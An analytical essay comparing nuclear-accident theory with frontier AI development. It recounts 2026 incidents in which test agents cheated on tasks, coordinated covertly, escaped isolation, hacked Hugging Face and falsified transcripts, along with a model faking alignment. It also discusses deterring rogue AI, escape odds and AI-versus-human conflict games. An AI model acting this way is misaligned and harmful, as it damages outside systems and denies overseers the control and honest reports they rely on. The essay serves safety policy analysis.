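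Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls Sagan's debate with Waltz an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. This asymmetry also weakens Sagan's position, since no period of peace, however long, could refute him. His theory is easier to test when it predicts which safeguards will fail or how organisations will respond to the failures.

The calculation assumes that each year carries the same risk, but much of the danger probably came in a few crises, such as those over Cuba and Berlin. If so, the superpowers passed a handful of severe tests rather than 77 equal ones, and the quiet years are weak evidence of how they would handle another crisis. A record of five years without a catastrophe, roughly what an AI developer could point to, is even weaker evidence because it would rule out only a yearly risk above about 45 percent.

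### Learning from near misses

Counting near misses does not by itself narrow the range of possible risks, even though there have been many of them. Suppose there had been 30 serious near misses in 77 years, none of which led to war. By the same shortcut, each could have had up to a 10 percent chance of doing so, and the yearly risk could be as high as 3.9 percent. If there had been 60, the limit for each would fall to 5 percent, but they would have happened twice as often, so the yearly limit would still be 3.9 percent.

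It is more informative to ask whether someone had planned the safeguard that worked and how many others remained. In 1979 and 1980 the satellites and radars worked as designed, and the president would still have had to order any launch. These cases favour the high-reliability theorists more than Sagan allows. The Duluth alarm ended because an officer thought to drive onto a runway, and the missile test at Vandenberg passed safely because of what did or didn't happen in Moscow. These incidents support Sagan more strongly, since nobody could expect such protection to work every time.

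Even the worst of these accidents might not have led to war. In an essay on accidental war, Schelling pointed out that accidents can cause wars only by triggering decisions, so preventing war requires restraining those decisions as well as preventing accidents. This supports part of Waltz's argument, because a leader who expects retaliation has good reason to doubt a warning and wait. But as Schelling also knew, a leader who fears losing vulnerable missiles has reason to launch them rather than wait. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought that American plans in the late 1970s to launch while under attack had weakened the rule that officers should first confirm that an attack was real.

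An organisation can be highly reliable and still unsafe. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argued that high-reliability research is of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. In June 1980, SAC's crews reliably followed their training in response to a false message. In a worse crisis, the same quick obedience might have alarmed Soviet officers.

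The number of reported near misses does not by itself show how safe a system is. Many reports may mean that the system is dangerous, or that its operators are honest and its safeguards are catching their errors. Few reports may mean that it is safe, or that operators are hiding mistakes because they fear punishment. The Malmstrom officers' conduct came to light only because Sagan went looking for it decades later.

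## AI developers in the light of accident theory

Waltz expected any owner of nuclear weapons to look after them, because it could lose everything through a mistake. A similar argument applies to companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Sagan's answer applies too, since these companies are organisations whose staff follow routines and overlook warnings. In the summer of 2026 several of them reported that AI systems under test had broken into other people's computers, so we can now compare both arguments with events.

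### What a careless developer stands to lose

An AI company needs customers who trust its products and investors who expect it to survive. A serious accident could drive both groups away and bring lawsuits and hostile regulation. If the company lost control of a superintelligence, its executives might die along with everyone else. Self-driving cars offer a small example of the commercial harm an accident can do. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis fourteen months later.

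Optimists can add that some organisations already run dangerous technology safely. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that people and the AI they use for a high-risk task must together work as a high-reliability organisation. The norms for safety researchers in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) resemble the habits of such organisations, such as a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to simplify. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control of AI, and think controlling it will be a growing part of many jobs.

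Fear of loss is a limited safeguard, however. An essay in Noema points out that once a disaster would cost more than a company could pay, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and its project has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the company should be willing to spend up to $1 billion to prevent it. If the damage would be $10 trillion, society should be willing to spend up to $100 billion, but the company still has a financial reason to spend only $1 billion. Executives' fear for their own lives could make up the difference if they believe the danger is real. The essay recommends punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

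Fear can also encourage people to hide mistakes. Cruise's report to federal safety regulators left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and the company later admitted the report was false.

### Why accidents might be normal

Maas (2018) argued in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Nobody can fully trace why a neural network produces a particular output, and networked systems can act faster than a supervisor can intervene. Staff working to a deadline may not report small anomalies. Extra safety devices may lead operators to trust a machine too much.

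Maas allowed that the risk may be modest where people have time to check a decision before acting on it, or where everyone involved wants the system to be safe, as in health care. He thought neither condition held on the battlefield or in cyberspace, where rivals compete and speed is an advantage.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the companies themselves in his 2025 essay for the Perry World House and RAND collection. He wrote that outside experts typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He doubted that better testing explained the change, because he would then have expected companies to fix more known faults before release. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and AI coding tools, including Anthropic's, still cheated on programming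 problems. Brundage also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that let it relax its safeguards if its competitors did.

The product faults are weak evidence, because they did little harm and Brundage doesn't count the faults that companies fixed. The policies are stronger evidence, since the companies themselves expected competition to put pressure on their standards. Brundage wants governments to set safety and security standards that inspectors can verify worldwide, so that a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one.

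Safe operation can make people less careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had seen damage to the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until engineers who wanted to postpone a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

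Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, see the same drift in AI companies. They blame pressure to release products, false confidence from past success, internal divisions that keep warnings from reaching decision-makers, and weak outside oversight. Their example of weak oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. Similarly, AI developers write their own safety policies, test their own models and decide whether the results are acceptable.

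Barkett and colleagues looked for common causes in three cases, all of them disasters. As they acknowledge, these cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends in failure. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses a similar idea to reconcile the two theories of accidents. Good practices can hold off accidents for years, but if staff gradually abandon them, an unlikely event can set off a normal accident.

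### A developer on Perrow's two axes

Frontier AI is very complex in Perrow's sense, because developers can't foresee everything a trained model will do. Developers also run thousands of copies at once on shared computers, where the copies can affect one another. Maas warned that engineers might not recognise a near miss, because nobody knows what one would look like in such an opaque system.

Coupling varies much more. A company can stop a training run or leave a model switched off for a month without anything overheating, so in this respect a laboratory is more like the university in Perrow's examples than a reactor. The coupling tightens when agents can act on outside computers within seconds, or when a company publishes a model it cannot recall. Jackson notes that much of the promise of AI agents comes from adding them to complex systems in which Perrow already expected accidents.

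A developer also has more control over coupling than a reactor's operators do. It can decide how many agents to run, which systems they can access, and how long they work before a person checks on them.

### The conditions for high reliability

High-reliability theorists expect leaders to put safety first and pay for it. AI companies spend money on safety. Gizmodo reported that from early April 2026, Anthropic moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to work on security, reliability and privacy, which took priority over other work where necessary. OpenAI has an internal group of safety leaders and a board committee that oversees safety. But the executives who pay for safety also decide when to release products, and their companies lose sales if they wait.

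Developers switch off some of the safeguards that protect the public when they test how dangerous a model could be, so the newest and least understood models may run with the fewest safeguards when they need them most. Companies also use AI models to check what other models do, but if a company trained both in similar ways, they might fail together, like two alarms on the same power supply.

Navies have had decades to train junior crew on aircraft carriers to stop work when they see a problem, while no leading AI laboratory is much more than ten years old. Barkett and colleagues argue that safety researchers' concerns may not affect release decisions, and cite researchers who resigned publicly because they thought their employers put products before safety.

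AI developers have an unusual advantage in learning from mistakes, because they can repeat a test thousands of times and record each step. They are less well placed to learn from one another. Maas expected companies to withhold accident details that might reveal how their models worked.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it didn't intend to release. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Many agents tried to cheat, shared what they found, and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn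 how the test's automatic scoring worked.

If Waltz's reasoning applied to OpenAI, its staff should have caught the early signs. In its technical report, OpenAI describes several:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not stop the message board |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to the hacking test | Advised that the test need not stop |
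| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal server | Rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert from the security monitoring | Investigated, and stopped the tests |

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, the day after testing resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents might be the attackers, and said so publicly on 21 July.

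Much of this resembles what Sagan described. After the discovery of 5 July, engineers blocked the weaknesses they had found in the server, but the leaders of incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication. American officials had similarly blamed a chip for the false warnings of 1980. The server was also a safeguard that created a new danger. OpenAI had set it up partly so that agents would not need direct internet access, but it became their main link to one another and to the outside.

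Tight coupling explains less, because about eight weeks passed between the first observation in May and the day OpenAI stopped the tests, which gave its staff time to stop and think. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the company's admission that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The normalization of deviance fits better, because by late June staff could observe the agents' message board without thinking that they had to stop the test.

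The company had also taught the agents some of this behaviour. Its investigators found that cheating had increased during the training runs that led up to the incident. In one case the training process rewarded an agent for copying the answer it was supposed to work out for itself.

For nuclear near misses, it helped to ask whether a planned safeguard had ended the danger. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, so a planned safeguard ended the danger there, but OpenAI's own safeguards did not. Activity on the main message board fell after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR could not find out why the runs ended.

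### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published its account on 26 August, a little over six weeks after the break-in, and was much more candid than the armed forces had been after October 1962. It now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models during training and testing. Previously it did this mainly when its own staff used AI for programming. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This expectation resembles the rule on aircraft carriers that lets a junior sailor stop a landing, and it reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June.

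The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is encouraging, but a monitor designed after an accident ought to detect that accident, and the next one may look different.

OpenAI also let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers spent six days at its offices and read over a thousand transcripts, partly with the help of AI agents they described as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and could remove non-public information from the report, and the researchers did not examine how the company had responded. They also admitted they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

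METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. It says a full investigation might take weeks or months. Barkett and colleagues suggest a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes independently of the airlines and their regulator. Such a body could have asked why staff let the test continue on 27 June, a question METR's terms excluded.

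### Repeated incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models should have had no internet access, but a company running the tests had misconfigured its system. Anadolu Agency reported that the faulty tests went back to April. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a further case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took actions that testers had not authorised after they deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers both disclosures.

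In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has added tests that target the behaviour directly, but says the most worrying behaviour is still hard to find before release. Axios reported that Meta had also found its models hacking real systems during tests. Three companies had similar accidents within a few months, which suggests that the causes lie more in how the industry trains and tests its models than in one firm's carelessness.

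The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer, which the company disclosed only in late September. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past the limits on its internet access. OpenAI had added new safeguards before restarting its largest planned training run on 28 August, about three weeks earlier.

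OpenAI responded faster the second time. It stopped the affected run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in all other work in which its most capable models used tools. This suggests that the company had learned to react to escapes but could not yet prevent them.

### Pauses and promises

The pauses are the best evidence for the optimists. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the break-in. On 18 August it announced that it had halted some other training for two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned runs were still on hold. OpenAI said the new safeguards had come at "great cost". It later said that many projects would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

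Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company stopped outside testing of its unreleased models' hacking skills and briefly stopped its own.

In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This time the company found the fault before release and gave up a product because of it, as a high-reliability theorist would hope. Outsiders can't tell how bad the results were, or whether the company would have released the model if there had been no scandals that year.

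Anthropic had once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped the pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Brundage had already noticed similar clauses in AI companies' policies in 2025.

Anthropic nevertheless paused some training that summer, when its new policy required less of it. The pauses lasted weeks at a time, and Anthropic's main rival was also holding back training, so they give only limited support to the optimistic view that what a company does matters more than what it promises. Nobody has yet seen a leading company stop for long while its competitors kept going, which is the situation the old pledge was meant to cover.

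The record therefore supports parts of each theory. Developers accepted real losses, told the public a good deal and improved their responses. They also missed warnings for weeks, suffered similar failures after making repairs, and in one case learned of the damage after the victim had announced it. None of this shows how they would behave under heavier pressure, for example if a rival seemed about to reach AGI. An investigator of the July break-in called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last, on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

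### Competing in a world of AI accidents

Jackson starts from the pessimists' conclusion. He thinks governments and companies should assume that normal AI accidents will happen, and should plan to maximize AI's benefits net of the harm from accidents. He describes four futures, ranging from occasional small "fires" that do minor harm to a "firestorm" in which accidents do far more harm than AI does good. The country that wins the race to advanced AI may not benefit overall, because it then has to live with the accidents for years.

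Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose the winner gains 100 a year from AI and loses 90 to accidents, leaving 10. A rival that starts two years later but loses 5 percent less to accidents keeps 14.5 a year. Its total gains overtake the winner's about six and a half years after the winner started. If the winner instead loses 102 a year to accidents, it ends each year 2 worse off while the rival gains 3.1. But if the winner loses only 50, the rival doesn't catch up until 42 years after the winner started. Resilience therefore matters most when accidents use up nearly all the benefits, and a country that expects small losses from accidents still has good reason to hurry.

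Jackson's argument gives a company a commercial reason to care about accidents, including ones its competitors cause, but less reason to prevent accidents that harm someone else. Much of the harm from OpenAI's test fell on Hugging Face, and better defences there would not have made OpenAI's testing safer. In his worse scenarios, Jackson expects the damage to spread between firms and across borders. The more it spreads, the more his strategy needs to be combined with liability or regulation that makes developers pay for the harm they do to others.

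### What nuclear operators never had to do

An AI company has to release new models to millions of customers to earn next year's income. Officers of the Strategic Air Command had reasons to take risks, such as military readiness and their service's budget, but they had no such commercial pressure, and this difference strengthens Brundage's argument. Sales also give AI companies information that the Air Force never had. Customers find faults in a model within days and complain about them in public, whereas nobody outside the armed forces could report a fault in a missile's wiring.

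Nuclear crews also worked with equipment that changed slowly. The B-52 bomber and the Minuteman missile stayed in service for decades, so crews could correct a procedure and expect the correction to last. AI developers retrain or replace their models every few months. If a company produces a new model every four months, five years without a catastrophe cover fifteen different systems. Even if all fifteen were equally dangerous, that record could not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a risk of up to about 18 percent for each. Each new model is usually more capable than the one before, so the record of earlier models is weak evidence about the next one.

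Nuclear crews could rehearse a launch without a live warhead, but AI developers can only learn what a model can do by letting it try. These tests caused the accidents in the summer of 2026.

AI developers have an important advantage over the Cold War superpowers in that they can pause. OpenAI and Anthropic could stop part of their work and lose only time and money, whereas a superpower that switched off its nuclear forces for two weeks to repair them would have had to worry that the enemy might attack. A government that saw AI as the key to its survival might not let developers pause, because it would fear a pause as the superpowers feared being disarmed.

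Investigators of AI accidents may also have to consider a new possibility, that the AI itself falsified the evidence. At Malmstrom, people altered the records of what they had done, whereas METR found that agents in the July incident had successfully falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

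## Can a misaligned AI be deterred?

Cold War strategists had to study the aims of enemy leaders, but not of nuclear warheads, which have none. A misaligned AI system may have aims, in the sense that it keeps working towards some result and changes its methods when people get in its way, whether or not it is conscious. If so, people might try to deter it much as they deter a hostile government.

### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

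Herman Kahn considered a similar problem in *On Thermonuclear War*, where he imagined a weapon that acts without any human decision. In the passage, reprinted by Air Force Magazine as *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014), the machine costs $10 billion and its only function is to destroy all human life. Its builders bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets the machine off. Soviet leaders would have little reason to doubt the threat, because no president would have to decide to carry it out.

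Kahn then imagined a version to deter lesser offences, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. Its computer would have enough information about world affairs to detect when the Soviet Union had broken any of a long list of American rules, and would then blow up the world. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own machine and the two governments to race to publish their rules first. The lists would almost certainly conflict, because the first rule on each would probably forbid the other side from having a Doomsday Machine.

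Kahn used doomsday machines to expose flaws in some of the strategic thinking of his day, and he rejected the machines mainly because people could not control them. A programming error might end the world. Even without one, deterrence might fail, and the machine would then kill too many people with no chance for anyone to intervene. Letting leaders control the trigger would not solve this, because no country would spend billions to give a few people that power over everyone else. Kahn had once hesitated to discuss doomsday machines in case some colonel asked for one, but to his surprise everybody thought them unacceptable.

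A misaligned AI that nobody can switch off resembles the Doomsday Machine, because people can no longer intervene. But the Doomsday Machine's builders publish the rule it follows, since a secret rule would deter nobody, and an enemy who understands the rule can survive by obeying it. Developers could not publish a misaligned AI's rules, because they did not intend its goals and may not know them. The AI can also choose when to act, change its plans as people respond, and try to hide that it is a threat.

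People might still build something like Kahn's machine on purpose. Some commitments are believable only if no human can cancel them, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that this gives people a reason to hand the decision to an AI agent. Rivals might then race to commit themselves first, much as Kahn expected the two governments to race to publish their rules. No computer in 1960 could have judged whether a foreign government had broken a complicated code of conduct, but an AI system might be able to.

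### What deterrence requires of its target

According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), deterrence relies on an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. A powerful AI outside human control probably wouldn't fit this description. A fourth condition, from Schelling, is that the adversary must expect to be left alone if it complies.

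| Condition | A rival government | A misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener can identify it | Has leaders and a territory | May run as many copies in several countries |
| It values something within reach | Its people, its power, its survival | Has unknown goals, but probably needs computing power |
| It knows of the threat and believes it | Hears the threat and may doubt it | May know exactly what the threat would cost the people making it |
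| It expects to be spared if it holds back | Usually does | May expect its owner to replace it anyway |

An AI system is a file that can run on any suitable computer. If a misaligned system copied itself to rented servers in three countries, anyone who wanted to punish it would have to find every copy. Attacking the servers would also harm the host countries and the servers' other customers. Meanwhile, thousands of copies of the same model might be doing legitimate work in offices and hospitals.

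AI agents don't always behave alike. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies theories of crime to AI incidents, describes agents that recognised a rule, some of which broke it while others held back. A threat to delete them all would give the obedient ones no reason to obey. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that copies of the first AGI would share one goal and act together. The copies would then be a single opponent, but it could lose many of them without giving up its goal.

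The next difficulty is finding something the AI would mind losing. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so fines and prison may not deter them. Giving them such values could backfire, because an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that cared about its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

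An AI needs computing power to pursue almost any goal, so a threat to cut off that power should matter to almost any AI. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much an AI would give up to keep running. An agent like those that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test was scored, would lose little if someone switched it off once it had the answer.

An AI might understand threats better than any human opponent. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that the public text used to train models includes the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour and their debates about how to counter it. An AI could also recognise a hollow threat. Suppose a government threatens to shut down every data centre where a rogue model might be running. If hospitals and banks depend on the same data centres, the shutdown could do more damage than the AI has done,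 and the AI could work this out. The United States had similar difficulty making its nuclear threats over Berlin credible. Threats to shut down AI become less credible as people rely on it more.

People would also find it hard to tell whether a threat had worked. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Anthropic produced a misaligned version of its model Claude to see whether it would hide its goal during safety tests. The model decided to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed them, and this good behaviour would have looked like successful deterrence.

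The hardest condition to meet is that the AI must expect to be spared if it behaves well. Software companies routinely replace old products. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less than one with an 80 percent overlap, so the owner will replace it. A misaligned AI that understood this would expect to lose everything even if it behaved well, so a further threat would give it no more reason to do so.

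Experience so far offers little support for deterrence by punishment. *Deviant Machines* finds nothing in the incidents it examines that corresponds to classical deterrence, in which an offender holds back because it expects a penalty. It does cite two cases from elsewhere that resemble a weaker effect, in which penalties change how offenders offend but not whether they do. If penalties during training are the only punishment available, they may teach a model to avoid detection. For example, a model penalised for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing it down, and the developer would then lose one of its best ways of noticing the cheating. These incidents involved systems well short of AGI. An AGI might anticipate penalties better, but it would also be better at evading them.

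### Making the attempt fail

Denial requires much less of the opponent than punishment does. A system that can't get into a network can't damage it, whatever its goals, even if it never realises that anyone is trying to deter it.

But even good defences can fail against an opponent that keeps trying. Suppose an AI has a 1 percent chance of escaping each time it tries. If nobody notices its failures, it has about a 63 percent chance of escaping within 100 attempts. If its operators notice half of the failures and immediately shut down every copy, its chance of ever escaping is only about 2 percent. If they notice one failure in ten, the chance is about 9 percent. So detecting attempts and acting on them, which OpenAI was slow to do in the summer of 2026, can matter as much as blocking them.

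A strategic AI might make no attempts until it expected to succeed. Denial would deter such an AI, but only while people's defences improved as fast as its abilities. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* recommends disciplined monitoring, studying rogue AI on a machine disconnected from other networks, and preparing teams and resources before a malicious system escapes. These measures would help even if nobody knew the system's goals.

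### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's exercise on uncontrolled AI agents tested how officials might respond if denial failed. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, using RAND's usual "Day After" format. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts.

In the first part, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second part, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. They do not communicate with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

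The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before it spread. Since they could hardly prepare to confront China while asking for its help, they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and drones.

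The players also found that they lacked several things they needed:

- They did not know which machines were most at risk, or whether the government could shut some of them down without shutting down all of them.
- They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised.
- They wanted a way to counterattack, and their suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.
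- They wanted rules of engagement for a kind of opponent that no government had faced before.
- They wanted a private channel to Beijing, which the two governments have since agreed to create.

Some players thought civilians should help by destroying infected machines. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

The players asked for ways to deter governments that might exploit the crisis. For the AI itself, they wanted to know more about its motives and psychology, so that somebody might communicate with it. This is weak evidence that a rogue AI could not be deterred, because RAND's designers had decided in advance that the agents would not communicate and that nobody would know what they wanted. The exercise is better evidence about the human side, since experienced people could not choose a response, let alone make a threat, until they knew whom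 they were dealing with.

### A game between humans and AI

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, wrote the essay on nuclear deterrence and AGI discussed at the start. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they model the conflict between humans and a misaligned AI as a two-player game. Each player can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the AI. The AI attacks by doing whatever would permanently stop people from interfering with it. In each cell of the table, the first number is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

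| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. That order reflects the assumptions that a successful attacker takes everything that survives, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that fighting destroys resources. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could each have had 3,000. Salib and Goldstein think each side would try to disable the other for good, since an AI that killed only the chief executive who wanted to shut it down would face a much larger human response.

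They considered whether people could escape this trap by promising not to delete AI systems. With their numbers, this could work. Humans could exploit an obedient AI but treat it well enough to give it a payoff of 1,500, more than the 1,000 it could expect from fighting, and still keep 3,500 for themselves.

But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no promise of this kind would work. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. They would also be tempted to break the promise later, because anything they gave the AI would come out of their own share.

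Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. A court could make a company hand over computing time it owed, but a contract in which both sides promised never to attack would be worthless, because if either broke it there might be no court left to enforce it.

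In Salib and Goldstein's example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and trade can continue after that. They cite evidence that commerce has made people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until they went to war in 1914.

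### How this compares with Schelling's mutual fear

In Schelling's model of surprise attack, each side strikes only out of fear of the other. Salib and Goldstein's first game is worse, because each side would attack even if it were certain the other would not. Giving AIs contract rights turns it into a game like Schelling's, in which peace and war are both possible and the outcome depends largely on what each side expects.

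*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes this danger from the human side. If people expect a misaligned AGI to turn against them, it is rational for them to shut it down first, and the AGI can foresee this.

Trade reduces the danger much as protected missiles do in Schelling's model, because each side must be more afraid of an attack before attacking makes sense. Let V be the total value of future trade to each side, and p the chance that the other side will attack. Attacking is worth 1,000p + 5,000(1 − p), and trading is worth V(1 − p). Attacking is better when p is greater than (V − 5,000)/(V − 4,000).

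| Trades expected | Value to each side | Attack if the other's chance of attacking is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 80% |
| 4,667 | 14,001 | 90% |

At 1,667 trades, peace is barely possible, since the slightest suspicion would make either side attack. It becomes robust only when both expect far more trade than that, as Salib and Goldstein do. They also argue that people should grant the rights before AI systems are dangerous, so that the AI has less reason to expect an attack. Since people could have taken everything a weak AI produced, they would be giving something up by granting it rights, which would make the gesture more believable.

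### An AI that no longer needs to trade

An AI strong enough to win easily has no need to bargain. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and write that if the first AIs people consider for rights are already that strong, "We are dead either way." But they argue that such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful. It would need to win with almost no risk and without much damage to the things it wanted, including damage people did deliberately as they lost.

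The AI would also have to gain nothing from human work. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing either to produce 100 units of research or to repair 50 servers. For each server it repairs, it gives up two units of research, so it gains by hiring a person to do the repair for less than that, even if it is far better than people at both jobs. But if the energy and land the person needed could bring the AI more than two units, it would do better without the person. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy might reach this point.

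Even if bargaining remains possible, people may get little from it. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 40 percent from fighting, and avoiding war would save the other 20 percent for them to share. If the AI had a 95 percent chance of winning, it could expect 76 percent from fighting and would accept no less in a peaceful settlement, which would leave people with at most 24 percent.

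Rights might also help a fairly weak AI become a strong one, because it could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein answer that without rights a dangerous AI would attack anyway, so at worst the rights delay the conflict. They admit that a delayed war could be much worse for people. To prevent this, they would deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves without oversight or keep their activities private, and would attach legal duties to the rights they grant. Penalties would depend on how much a violation could have helped the AI gain power, even if it had done no harm yet.

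These duties would rely on monitoring that people may not be able to do. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people should also keep the means to make a conflict damaging for the AI, such as a shutdown system that works some of the time. They also suggest a device that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips if an AI took over. This small Doomsday Machine avoids Kahn's worst objection, because it wouldn't kill everyone if it failed, but it could still go off by mistake. The AI could also study it, disable it or persuade someone to turn it off.

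In the model, attack is also less tempting than it would be in reality. An attacker ends up with 5,000 no matter how many trades came before, whereas a real attacker would also keep what it had already earned. Peace would therefore last only if future trade were always worth more than victory.

Salib and Goldstein write that if players valued later gains less than immediate ones, more trades would generally be needed. But more trades would be enough only if the difference were very small. If each trade counted 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would be the better choice no matter how long trade could continue. Players might discount the future this heavily if they expected the arrangement to break down, for instance because a stronger AI was about to appear.

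### Whose promise is it?

A government usually honours treaties its predecessors signed, but an AI's promise may not bind its successors. A developer might retrain the system, leaving its contracts to a model with different goals, or replace it with a new model that never agreed to them. One copy of an AI could also secretly break a bargain that the others kept in public. Salib and Goldstein do not settle how to count AI systems, though they think the first AGI might act as a single agent.

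In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Guive Assadi proposes similar rights, but only for systems whose goals are fairly consistent across situations. He thinks property rights make little sense for a model such as Claude Opus 4.5. This restriction helps with the problem of successors only if developers do not change the systems' goals afterwards.

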